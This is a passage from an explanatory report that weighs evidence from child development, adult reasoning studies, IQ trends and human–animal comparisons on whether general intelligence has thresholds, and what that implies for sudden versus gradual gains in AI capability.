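The design of the test explains much of this result. Commons and colleagues wrote questions for five separate levels and none for the space between them, and their theory defines the levels as whole numbers. If the bars at a high jump are set only at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, the large gaps between the bars are not evidence of gaps between the jumpers' abilities. The result does show that Commons and colleagues could predict which questions people would find hard.

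Gaps in difficulty don't imply jumps in ability either. Someone with a 50% chance on the hardest question at one level has a 34% chance on a question 0.66 points harder. As her ability grows, that 34% rises smoothly to 50% and beyond. Van der Maas and Molenaar point out that the Rasch model cannot represent a true jump, because it gives a single chance of success for each combination of ability and difficulty. With hysteresis, the same combination would have two possible chances of success, depending on whether the child had already switched. Since Commons and colleagues tested each adult only once, they could not observe anyone moving between levels. They accept that development may happen within the gaps.

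### Are the jumps local or general?

Even if children's reasoning does sometimes develop in jumps, the evidence counts against the second part of Piaget's claim, that a jump reorganises the whole mind. Most children understand that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number well before they understand that reshaping an object doesn't change its volume. A child can therefore accept the same principle in one case and deny it in the other. Piaget knew about these delays and called them *décalages*. They are hard to reconcile with his claim, because a reorganisation of the whole mind should let children understand both cases at about the same time.

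Hosenfeld and colleagues note that researchers have also found signs of a jump in volume conservation, although by then a child has usually understood number for some time. They suggest that analogical reasoning may have "several domain-specific discontinuities". Performance on the balance scale also suggests that reasoning develops separately in different domains, since many adults who mastered conservation long ago never learn to multiply weight by distance.

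Separate jumps could still have a general cause. If a child's working memory grows steadily and helps with every kind of problem, each skill might improve suddenly at a different age, one at six and another at nine, without any sudden change in the child as a whole. Stevenson and Hickendorff found only partial support for this idea. Children with better working memory started in more advanced phases but did not progress faster with training.

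A direct test would follow the same children across several skills and see whether their jumps coincide. The conservation, balance-scale and analogy studies each concentrated on one skill, so they can't rule out some link between jumps in different skills. So far, the jumps seem specific to each skill, and only some children show them. Someone who believes in a mechanism threshold could accept this and argue that the general mechanism is at work from infancy, and that later jumps occur when it produces a new method. The balance-scale and analogy studies can't test that argument because their youngest children were already four.

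## Do some adults never reach abstract reasoning?

If some adults have general intelligence and others don't, the dividing line is most likely to be at Piaget's last stage. Many teenagers and adults fail his tests of abstract reasoning. Someone who believes in a population threshold could say that those who pass have general intelligence and the others don't.

### The pendulum problem

Piaget called this kind of abstract reasoning formal operational. A formal reasoner starts from what might be true, works out what would follow from each possibility, and then checks. Ginsburg and Opper (1988) describe one of the tests in *Adolescence*. The participant gets a weight on a string and can change the length of the string, the weight, the height of the drop and the force of the push. The participant has to find out which of these determines how fast the pendulum swings back and forth, and the correct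 answer is the length.

| | Short string | Long string |
|---|---|---|
| Light weight | Fast | Slow |
| Heavy weight | Fast | Slow |

A ten-year-old experimenting with a pendulum correctly noticed that longer strings swing more slowly. To test the effect of weight, the child compared a light weight on a short string with a heavier one on a longer string, and decided that heavier weights swing more slowly. Because both weight and length had changed, the result couldn't show which mattered. A 15-year-old compared longer and shorter strings with the same weight, then repeated this with two other weights. She ruled out the height of the drop and the force of the push in the same way, and concluded that only length mattered.

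Formal reasoning also applies outside physics. In *Cognitive acceleration*, Adey describes a test in which pupils aged 12 to 18 read about a First World War naval battle and explained a commander's decisions. Weaker answers often assumed that the commander knew whatever the pupil knew, such as how many enemy submarines were nearby. Better answers separated the commander's knowledge from the pupil's, and the best also made sense of the commander's other options. Adey considers the better answers formal reasoning, although nobody can test such an explanation by rerunning the battle with one thing changed.

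### How many people pass?

Inhelder and Piaget's 1958 book reported no older teenagers who fell short of full formal reasoning. *Adolescent thinking à la Piaget* (Dulit, 1972) repeated two of their experiments and found full formal reasoning "far from commonplace" among average adolescents.

Shayer, Küchemann and Wylam (1976) tested about 10,000 British pupils aged 9 to 14, and only about a fifth showed formal reasoning. When Shayer tested a representative sample of 1,200 pupils aged 15 and 16, the proportion showing formal reasoning did not rise after 15, which suggests that the others were not just slow to develop. The UQ Learning Lab at the University of Queensland gives Shayer's figure for 16-year-olds as 30%.

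Adults do little better. Kuhn, Langer and colleagues (1977) tested 265 adolescents and adults. Only about 30% of the adults had fully mastered formal reasoning, though most of the others showed some. The UQ Learning Lab also cites a 2014 study of trainee primary school teachers in which only 12% reasoned formally. These trainees were postgraduates who had already learned a great deal of unfamiliar material, so a test that 88% of them fail is a poor test of whether someone has general intelligence.

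The proportion of people who pass also depends on the pass mark. *The Effects of Vocational Specialization and Content Familiarity on Formal Operational Performance* (Kinsler, 1984) reviews Western studies that divided formal reasoning into an early and an advanced level. The studies seldom found more than 50% of people at either level, and seldom more than 30% at the advanced one. If the test separated two kinds of mind, the proportion who pass shouldn't change so much when researchers mark more strictly.

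If genes determined who reaches abstract reasoning, the share of people who reach it shouldn't change much from one generation to the next. Shayer, Ginsburg and Coe (2007) gave more than 10,000 pupils in their first year of secondary school a test of volume and heaviness from a 1970s survey. Compared with pupils in 1976, boys scored lower by about one standard deviation and girls by about half. Genes can't change that fast, so the decline must come from what children do and learn, or from how seriously they take the test.

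### Piaget's second thoughts

In 1972 Piaget revised his account. Ginsburg and Opper report that he described his original participants as pupils from the "better schools in Geneva". He thought a very poor environment might delay formal reasoning or even prevent it. But he preferred the explanation that all normal people reach formal reasoning by the age of 20 at the latest, each in the areas that suit their talents and work. A mechanic might test possible engine faults one at a time, yet seem incapable of such reasoning when a psychologist gives them a pendulum problem.

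*Psychoanalytic Perspectives on Puberty and Adolescence* (Diem-Wille, 2021) illustrates the idea with drawing. Children improve at drawing a person in much the same way until they can use perspective. From about age 11 they differ more and more, and by then the quality of the drawing has nothing to do with intelligence.

Some of the best support for Piaget's revision comes from hunters in the Kalahari desert. Ginsburg and Opper quote two Western scientists who discussed tracking animals with them. The hunters proposed explanations for what they had seen, and made clear how certain they were and what kind of evidence they had. While tracking, they guessed from the footprints whether an animal was wounded and where it was heading, and dropped guesses that later signs contradicted. The scientists did not score the discussions as a test, so we can't say how many of the hunters reasoned this way.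 But the reasoning the scientists describe seems to have everything formal reasoning requires.

People are also inconsistent across Piaget's own tests. Kinsler cites several studies in which people who reasoned formally on one task failed to do so on another. In one, scores on four of Piaget's tasks correlated poorly with scores on problems that had the same logical structure but dealt with biology, history or literature. If the same person can reason formally about one subject but not another, we can't divide people into those who reason formally and those who don't.

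### Familiar material and training

Kinsler tested Piaget's revision directly with 60 students of carpentry or electrical wiring at vocational high schools. Each student did three tasks that required changing one thing at a time, one with metal rods that bend by different amounts, one with wiring, and one with wall braces. If Piaget was right, the students should have done best on the task from their own trade.

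The students did at least as well on the rods task as on the wiring or carpentry task. Lessons in wiring had taught both groups a method much like changing one thing at a time, which helped them on the wiring task. Lessons in carpentry had taught them ways of looking and working that hindered them on the carpentry task, even among students who had reasoned formally on other tasks. So whether familiar material brings out formal reasoning depends on whether people's experience has taught them a method that suits the problem.

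Everyday material has helped in other studies. Kinsler describes experiments by the psychologist Jan Sinnott in which people had to alter cake recipes or organise children for a camping trip. Familiarity improved their performance by as much as 25%.

Hints can also help adolescents reason formally. In a 1977 study that Kinsler reviews, Danner and Day gave adolescents increasingly explicit hints, and many who had first seemed to be at the concrete stage went on to reason formally. Day at first thought the hints had uncovered an ability the adolescents already had, partly because a comparison group in a later study improved without hints. Day later suggested instead that people can do things with help that they can't yet do alone. Neither interpretation suggests a permanent limit, because either the adolescents already had the ability and the original test underestimated them, or they were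 close to acquiring it.

A few hints might teach only a trick for one kind of puzzle. Adey describes a much longer programme for pupils aged 11 to 14. Every two weeks for two years, teachers replaced an ordinary science lesson with a lesson in reasoning. The pupils worked on problems they couldn't quite solve with their current ways of thinking, discussed them, and reflected on how they had reached an answer. Their reasoning improved more than that of comparison pupils. Up to three years after the programme ended, they also did better in national examinations in science, mathematics and English.

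The English results are the most interesting, because knowledge of pendulums doesn't help pupils write about a novel. Adey believes that the programme improved a general ability to process information. Critics suggest that it made pupils more confident, or that all the discussion improved their English separately. Adey proposed teaching a similar programme through history. If that improved results in science, it would be stronger evidence of a general effect.

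Training can also work in adults. After the trainee teachers had taught a mathematics version of the programme, the proportion who reasoned formally rose from 12% to 42%. Greater familiarity with the test may account for part of the rise, but the result shows that many adults who fail such a test can later pass it. More than half still didn't reach the formal level, and an average improvement doesn't prove that everyone can learn to.

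### Luria's interviews

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Uzbekistan to study how people there reasoned. The drive to collectivise farming was well under way, as Cole (1976) explains in the *Foreword* to the English translation of Luria's findings, so Luria could compare people who lived much as their grandparents had with people whose lives were changing fast. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria lists five groups, including illiterate peasants who farmed for themselves and illiterate women in remote villages, whom female researchers interviewed because men could not enter the women's quarters.

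In one problem, the researchers told villagers that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. They then asked what colour the bears in Novaya Zemlya are. Villagers who had been to school usually said white. Many of those who had not been to school said they couldn't know because they had never been there.

That answer is more logical than it looks. The villager reasons validly from his own premise, that you have to see a place to know about its animals. He refuses to rely on a stranger's word, and in ordinary life that is often sensible.

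Refusal can't explain all the results, though. The researchers also asked people to repeat such problems. Rozenberg Quarterly gives this example: precious metals don't rust; gold is a precious metal; does gold rust? People with schooling repeated the problem easily. Some without schooling turned it into a string of separate questions, or said that precious metals do rust. They hadn't taken the statements as parts of one argument, so they couldn't combine them to reach a conclusion.

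School is one place where people learn to answer questions about things they have never seen, using only the information in the question. Luria's comparisons can't show how much of the difference came from school, because the groups also differed in their work, their outlook and how they communicated. But all of these can change within a lifetime, so the interviews are weak evidence of a lasting division.

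### The Flynn effect

IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in many countries. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from nearly 4 million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 points a decade. Test makers periodically reset the average to 100, so the rise appears only when people take an old test or when researchers compare scores against old standards.

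If average scores rose 3 points a decade from 1900 to 2000, the average in 1900 was about 70 by the standards of 2000. The table shows how many people would fall below a fixed score in each year if the spread of scores also stayed the same.

| Fixed score (standards of 2000) | Below it in 2000 | Below it in 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 70 | 2% | 50% |
| 85 | 16% | 84% |

If general intelligence began at a score of 70, half the people of 1900 would have lacked it. That is very hard to believe of people who ran farms and businesses, learned trades and brought up children. Even a threshold of 55 would exclude about one in six of the people of 1900.

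A defender of the threshold could reply that people in 1900 were as intelligent as people today but did worse on the tests. The evidence partly supports this. Pietschnig and Voracek found that the gains were uneven, with scores rising by about 4 points a decade for reasoning about unfamiliar problems but only about 2 for acquired knowledge. Flynn thought that modern schooling and work had taught people to see the world in more abstract terms, and he drew on Luria's interviews to explain this. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the test rewards the answer that both are mammals.

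If the reply is right, there could still be a threshold, but a fixed score couldn't locate it. If the score gains were real gains in general intelligence, large numbers of people crossed any such threshold within a few generations, with almost no change in their genes. Otherwise, two people with the same score, one from 1900 and one from 2000, may differ in general intelligence.

### How a continuous scale becomes a set of levels

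Modern surveys of adult skills can also make it seem that people come in distinct kinds. The largest is the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?* (2024) reports its latest results, which cover about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies.

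The survey puts people and tasks on one scale from 0 to 500, much as the Rasch model does. An adult's score is the difficulty at which they have about a two-in-three chance of solving a task. The OECD divides the scale into levels. In literacy, Level 1 starts at 176 points, and a new level starts every 50 points up to Level 5 at 376. The table gives the average share of adults who score below two of these cutoffs.

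| | Below Level 2 | Below Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 26% | 88% |
| Numeracy | 25% | 86% |
| Adaptive problem solving | 29% | 95% |

(Adaptive problem solving means reaching a goal when the situation changes along the way, for example by replanning a route after a road closes.)

Adults below Level 2 in literacy can usually find a fact in a short, simple text but struggle with longer ones. That is a real disadvantage, and it helps governments to know how many people have it. But the OECD chose the cutoff for Level 2, and someone who scores 225 is almost as likely to succeed at any task as someone who scores 226, the lowest score in Level 2.

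The share below Level 2 also varies widely between countries. In literacy, it is about 10% in Japan and more than half in Chile. Differences in schooling, in how much people read at work and in whether they took the test in their first language are likelier explanations than a mental mechanism that nearly all Japanese people have and most Chileans lack.

About 18% of adults fall below Level 2 in all three skills. Because their difficulties are broad, they are more relevant to a population threshold than adults who are weak in only one skill. But the tasks all involve reading, and a single survey can't show what these adults could learn.

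### Would the division last?

To show a lasting division, researchers would need to find adults who reason badly in every field, including the ones they know best, and who still do so after long and skilful teaching. None of these studies identifies such a group, apart from people with severe intellectual disability. The strongest evidence for such a division is Shayer's finding that the share of people who can reason formally stops rising at about age 15. That suggests growing older isn't enough to produce formal reasoning, but the success of the teaching programme suggests that ordinary lessons may be part of the problem.

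The opposite claim, that every healthy adult could learn to reason formally about anything, is also unproven. Researchers usually report averages, which can rise even if some people learn nothing. A better study would pick out the adults who gained least, teach them for much longer, and test them in a subject the teaching had not covered.

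## What can differences among people and between species show about AI?

Research on adults has found no clear line between people who have general intelligence and people who lack it, except perhaps around the most severe disabilities. But people all have much the same kind of brain, so studying the differences between them may reveal little about what it takes to build a mind. The lack of a clear line may therefore be weak evidence that general intelligence comes in degrees and that AI will acquire it gradually.

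### Why smooth variation among people settles little

The problem is easiest to see as an explicit argument:

1. Human brains share one design. If general intelligence rests on a mechanism, nearly everybody has it.
2. A mechanism that nearly everybody has creates almost no differences between people. Their scores would still vary with memory, speed, health and schooling, and would form a smooth spread.
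3. If there is no such mechanism, scores would vary for the same reasons and form the same smooth spread.
4. A smooth spread is therefore about as likely with a mechanism threshold as without one, and can't tell us which is true.

Suppose someone thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and that a smooth spread is 95% likely under either one. If she then sees a smooth spread, she should still think them equally likely. A smooth spread is evidence against a population threshold, but a forecast about AI depends far more on whether there is a mechanism threshold or a performance threshold.

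To tell whether general intelligence depends on a separate mechanism, researchers need to study minds that might lack it, such as those of other species or people with brain injuries. If there is a threshold for having this mechanism, animals below it should fail at many unrelated kinds of new problem, however long they train. A patient who kept every old skill and a good memory, but could no longer learn anything of a new kind, would be strong evidence that the mechanism exists.

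AI allows a more direct test, because engineers can remove one part of a system and retrain the system without it. To show that general intelligence depends on that part, the removal would have to prevent learning in every unfamiliar subject but leave practised skills intact. If the system lost its practised skills too, the part might just be something it needs for everything it does, like a power supply.

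### The width of the human range

Some people use the similarity of human brains to argue for a jump in AI capability. Yudkowsky has argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together on the full scale of possible minds. If getting from one to the other also takes little engineering, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* finds that human intelligence appears to vary widely when measured by performance. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But these scores don't measure how much effort it takes to build a machine that can match them, and AI Impacts concludes that we can learn very little about the pace of AI from human variation.

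People would differ in ability however hard it was to improve a brain, because new harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them. Breaking a random part of a machine will often make it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would make it better. As an extreme case, the brain of someone who is brain-dead may have almost the same structure as a healthy one, but we wouldn't infer from this that an AI at the level of the dead brain is nearly at the level of the healthy one.

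Knowing what causes the variation would be more useful. For example, if people became much smarter when their brains used more energy, that would suggest that extra computing power brings large gains. The time AI has taken to get from weak human performance to the best human performance is more direct evidence.

### The argument from evolution

The best-known argument for a jump in AI capability compares people with apes. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) puts the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees at about 6 million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of great apes. Yet people have built cities and visited the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing similar. A modest biological change seems to have had enormous results, so a modest change to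 an AI might too.

One reply is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or industry, and AI Impacts doubts that humans were disproportionately better at surviving and reproducing than earlier hominids. By analogy, if a school trained only sprinters for years and then held its first long-jump contest, the results would seem sudden, because sprinters are often good at the long jump. A coach who had trained pupils for the long jump all along would have seen steady improvement.

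If this is right, selection for humanlike achievements could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. AI developers do aim at such achievements, so they should build the weaker versions first. But nobody knows whether a brain of that size could support humanlike abilities, and AI Impacts treats the question as open.

A second version of the argument is based on brain size. If tripling brain size made so much difference, adding hardware to an AI might bring disproportionate gains. But if hardware is such a cheap way to improve AI, developers will probably have bought a lot of it before they get close to AGI. Capability would then jump only if they suddenly became able to use much more.

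Chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, but the hominids more closely related to us are all extinct. According to *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), this is why the human mind looks so separate. A museum that displayed only the first telephone and the latest smartphone would similarly make the change between them look like a single leap.

### Is human success due to culture?

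Another reply is that people owe their success more to accumulated culture than to individual brains. No single engineer could build an airliner from scratch. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) attributes human brilliance to the sharing of information within communities, not to innate brainpower. MacLean (2016) quotes a prediction that a child who somehow grew up alone on a desert island would, as an adult, have cognitive skills that differ little from those of other great apes.

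Evidence from prehistory fits this view. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of signs made by some of the first hunter-gatherers to reach Central Europe. These sequences could hold roughly as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia more than 30,000 years later, though they may have recorded less than they could hold. If people already had the necessary brains, something else must explain why writing took so long to appear.

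MacLean points out, however, that explaining what culture does for people is different from explaining how they became so cultural. Chimpanzees that grow up among humans don't learn law or chemistry, so some change in individual minds must have made cumulative culture possible, though a small one may have been enough.

If each generation of a group invents ten useful techniques and passes on a fixed share, *p*, of everything it knows, the number of techniques levels off at 10/(1 − *p*).

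| Share passed on | Techniques in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |

If copying improves from 90% to 99%, a group's stock of techniques eventually grows tenfold, though nobody has become ten times cleverer. A group that starts with 100 techniques and begins to copy at 99% needs more than 200 generations, or over 5,000 years, to reach 900. The cultural explanation therefore allows a small change to have large effects, but those effects build up gradually and belong to the group rather than to any individual.

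### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether young children are already generally cleverer than apes, or only better at learning from others. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were still far from starting school. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks covered communication, learning from others and reading intentions. The table gives each group's share of correct responses, first as averages and then for three individual tasks.

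| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Fetching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children's lead was almost entirely in the social domain. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar amount in both domains. Herrmann and colleagues take this as strong support for the cultural explanation, which holds that children use special social skills to learn what their group knows, and that most of their other abilities follow from that.

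Children and chimpanzees scored equally overall on the physical tasks, but children did better at three of the four tasks about causes, and chimpanzees did far better at using the stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. The chimpanzees were also 10 years old on average, while the children were two and a half, so the equal scores are compatible with humans having a general advantage that appears later in childhood.

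The tasks may be too coarse to measure what separates species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable with those of apes, though monkeys have much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Apes also have some social understanding. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look in anticipation towards the place where someone wrongly thinks an object is, which suggests that they grasp false beliefs at some level.

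### Do animals have a general factor?

"General intelligence" in these comparisons means an advantage of one species over another. Researchers have also looked for a general factor among animals of the same species. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) conclude that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence in those animals.

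They add that a statistical factor is not enough, because it need not reflect reasoning or flexibility. Rodent studies increasingly meet the further criteria they propose, but researchers have hardly applied these to primates or birds. Further tests matter because inflexible behavior can look intelligent. A digging wasp measures its hole before placing a larva and some prey inside, but if something interrupts it, it has to start the whole sequence again. Skills that vary with experience are a better sign of general ability. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities readily see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not.

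*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so finding it in animals doesn't reveal how their minds work or evolved. Even if the factor in rodents reflects a real ability, it can't be what separates people from other animals, because rodents have it too. The rodent factor might be an early form of what people have, or mice's scores on different tests might correlate for an ordinary reason, such as differences in health.

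### A difference of kind

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) makes the strongest comparative case for a mechanism threshold. It argues that many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as which of two rivals is dominant, but only people can reason about relations between relations. A person can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though the two pairs look nothing alike. People also think in terms of roles. No visible feature is common to all mothers, but a person understands that a grandmother is the mother of a parent.

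Some animals pass tests that seem to require this. In one test, the animal sees two identical pictures, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different pictures, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues think animals solve such problems by judging how varied each display looks, and cite an experiment with two baboons and two people.

People and baboons both learned the task with sets of 16 pictures that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers then cut the sample set to two pictures, the people's scores hardly changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

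Entropy, a measure of variety, can explain this. It is 0 when all the pictures are alike. When they are all different, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so it is 4 for 16 pictures but only 1 for two. A baboon that compares amounts of variety can easily tell 4 from 0 but may miss the difference between 1 and 0. Someone who has the idea of "different" only needs to notice that the pictures don't match.

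Penn and colleagues think one system for higher-order relations probably serves language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds. They doubt that larger brains alone produced it, partly because of experience with a computer model of analogy. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts, so a network has to track who fills which role and still be able to swap them, which proved hard to achieve.

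They describe a gap between living species, but accept that it evolved largely through small steps and say that different species approximate parts of the human system to different degrees. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* calls it premature to reduce the gap to one trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare children to do so. This has some support, as chimpanzees find relational problems easier after learning symbols for "same" and "different".

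### A difference of capacity

People may instead have the same basic mental abilities as other primates, but with greater capacity. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that humans can store more information and move it between mental systems faster, and that this explains their advantages in language, tool use and social life.

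Some of their evidence comes from tasks that need no special human skill. In one, the learner sees three objects and finds food under the odd one out. The table gives the average number of trials learners needed to choose correctly 90% of the time.

| Learners | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |

Cats and raccoons still performed no better than chance after 4,800 trials. In a tapping task, baboons were reliably above chance only with sequences of three or four items, while people managed up to six.

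Being able to hold a few more items in memory can determine whether a learner finds a rule. For example, a repeating pattern is visible in ABAB but not yet in AB or ABA. Cantlon and Piantadosi simulated learners that search for a rule shorter than the sequence. When memory held fewer than four or five items, there was generally no such rule to find, so even an ideal learner could only memorise. With slightly more memory, the learner could find the pattern and extend it to longer sequences.

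Computer science has a similar result. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as its input grows to length *n*, it can recognise only patterns that a fixed memory could handle. It can't, for example, check whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. A small increase in memory can therefore let a machine solve a new class of problems, which in this report's terms is a performance threshold without a mechanism threshold.

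Slow learning doesn't prove that capacity is the cause. An animal that had no concept of "odd one out" would also need thousands of trials, because it would have to learn each set of objects separately. Children may learn faster partly because they understand from the situation what the experimenter wants. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that capacity is hard to measure directly and call for experiments that test whether it causes the differences. They make no claim about differences within a species, so the capacity that separates people from chimpanzees may not be what separates one person from another.

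### What each account predicts for AI

If culture explains human success, an AI should gain most from access to human knowledge. Large language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have probably made much of that gain already. Later progress would depend on how well AI systems add to what people know and build on one another's work. A jump could still follow if they learned to do this reliably with little human help.

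If Penn and colleagues are right, an AI without the relational mechanism would struggle with unfamiliar relations in every field, however large it was, and an AI that gained the mechanism should improve in many fields at about the same time. The success of large neural networks in mathematics and programming is a partial test, because both fields depend heavily on roles and variables. Cantlon and Piantadosi credit much of that success to scale rather than to hand-built representations, which makes it more likely that size contributes more than a little. The mechanism could still be necessary, because engineers have also changed the networks' design, and training could have produced the mechanism inside them.

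If capacity is what matters, AI should improve as networks and their training data grow. Each skill would appear when the system could handle enough information for it, so AI might make many small jumps at different times rather than a single leap to generality.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* raises the possibility that each human cognitive trait also exists in some other species, and that only the combination is unique. If so, an AI with all but one of the necessary abilities might improve suddenly when it gained the last, even if that ability was unremarkable on its own.

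### How training differs from evolution and childhood

These predictions all assume that AI development resembles the growth of natural minds, but the two differ in several ways. Evolution did not select for mathematical skill, whereas developers measure it and train for it. They are therefore likely to notice a new ability while it is still weak, rather than after it has gone unused for thousands of years. Developers can also keep and test every intermediate version of a model, while the intermediate species in human evolution are extinct.

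A larger brain needs more food throughout an animal's life, so brains grew slowly over many generations. A company that can afford the chips can multiply an AI's computing power in a single step. That makes a sudden advance easier in AI than it was in evolution, even if ability rises smoothly with size.

Children start with little knowledge and acquire it while their mental capacity is still growing. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people learn roughly 2,000 bits a day about word meanings between birth and adulthood. A language model usually has a fixed size during training and takes in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A copy of the trained model has everything the original learned, while no human generation has come close to passing on all its knowledge.

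Abilities also appear in a different order in AI than in animals and people. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) argues that animals have the main ingredients of human achievement, including invention and self-awareness, except complex language. Chatbots have the language but lack a body and, apparently, awareness. An AI can therefore write fluently about tools before it can handle one, which no child or ape has done. Describing such a system as "between a chimpanzee and a human" would be a poor guide to what it can do now and a worse one to what it will be able to do next.

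## How can steady gains in ability produce sudden gains in performance?

A little extra working memory can let a machine solve a new class of problems, so gradual growth in capacity can have sudden effects. Results can also jump for more ordinary reasons. Many tasks may need about the same level of ability, a single task may have many steps, or researchers may give no credit for answers that are nearly right.

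### The item response curve

An item response curve gives the chance of solving a task at each level of ability. It is S-shaped, and its usual formula is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *P* is the chance of success, *θ* (theta) is ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. The remaining symbol, *a*, is the task's discrimination, which is how steeply the curve rises. The Rasch model is the version in which *a* is the same for every task. Psychologists devised the formula for people, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models. The table gives the chance of success on a task of difficulty 0.

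| Discrimination (*a*) | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 50% | 99.995% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but the results look gradual in the top row and sudden in the bottom one. Where the rise starts also matters. When *a* is 2, going from −3 to −2 raises the chance of success only from 0.2% to 2%, so an AI's ability can improve for a long time before its success rate rises much.

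The curves for real tasks vary a lot in steepness. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted such curves to language models' results on eight safety tests and found that steepness, called discrimination, varied roughly tenfold within each test.

The average score on a test of many tasks jumps only if the tasks are about equally hard. Suppose ability rises from −1 to 1 and *a* is 2 for every task. If every task has a difficulty of 0, the average score rises from 12% to 88%. If the difficulties are spread evenly from −5 to 5, it rises only from 40% to 60%.

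The formula shows that a performance threshold doesn't require a new mechanism, or even a true discontinuity like the one in the cusp model of children's reasoning. But it can't show that ability itself grew smoothly, because researchers estimate ability, *θ*, from the same results they want to explain.

### Tasks with many steps

If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, the chance of completing it is *p*²⁰, where *p* is the chance of success at each step.

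| Success at each step | Success on all 20 steps | Longest task completed about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

The last column uses the formula ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Each time an AI cuts its errors tenfold, it can complete tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same progress would seem to be slowing down, since going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point.

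The calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Suppose instead that an AI misunderstands one task in ten and gets every step of it wrong, but does the other tasks perfectly. It still gets 90% of steps right, but it completes 90% of the tasks instead of 12%.

Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The planted errors did not have this effect on models trained to reason before answering, but they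 did on ordinary models told to reason step by step.

The calculation also assumes that one mistake makes the whole task fail. If an AI gets 90% of steps right at first but notices and fixes half its mistakes, 95% of steps end up right, and it completes 36% of the tasks. If it fixes nine mistakes in ten, it completes 82%. An AI that learns to check its work can therefore jump in performance even if it gets no more steps right on the first try.

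But correcting mistakes takes time, and some mistakes are permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, and describes an AI agent that sent a message to the wrong person.

Recent models still struggle with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether AI can write code for 3D scenes in which a chain of events unfolds correctly. On chains of 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short chains. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

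### Emergent abilities

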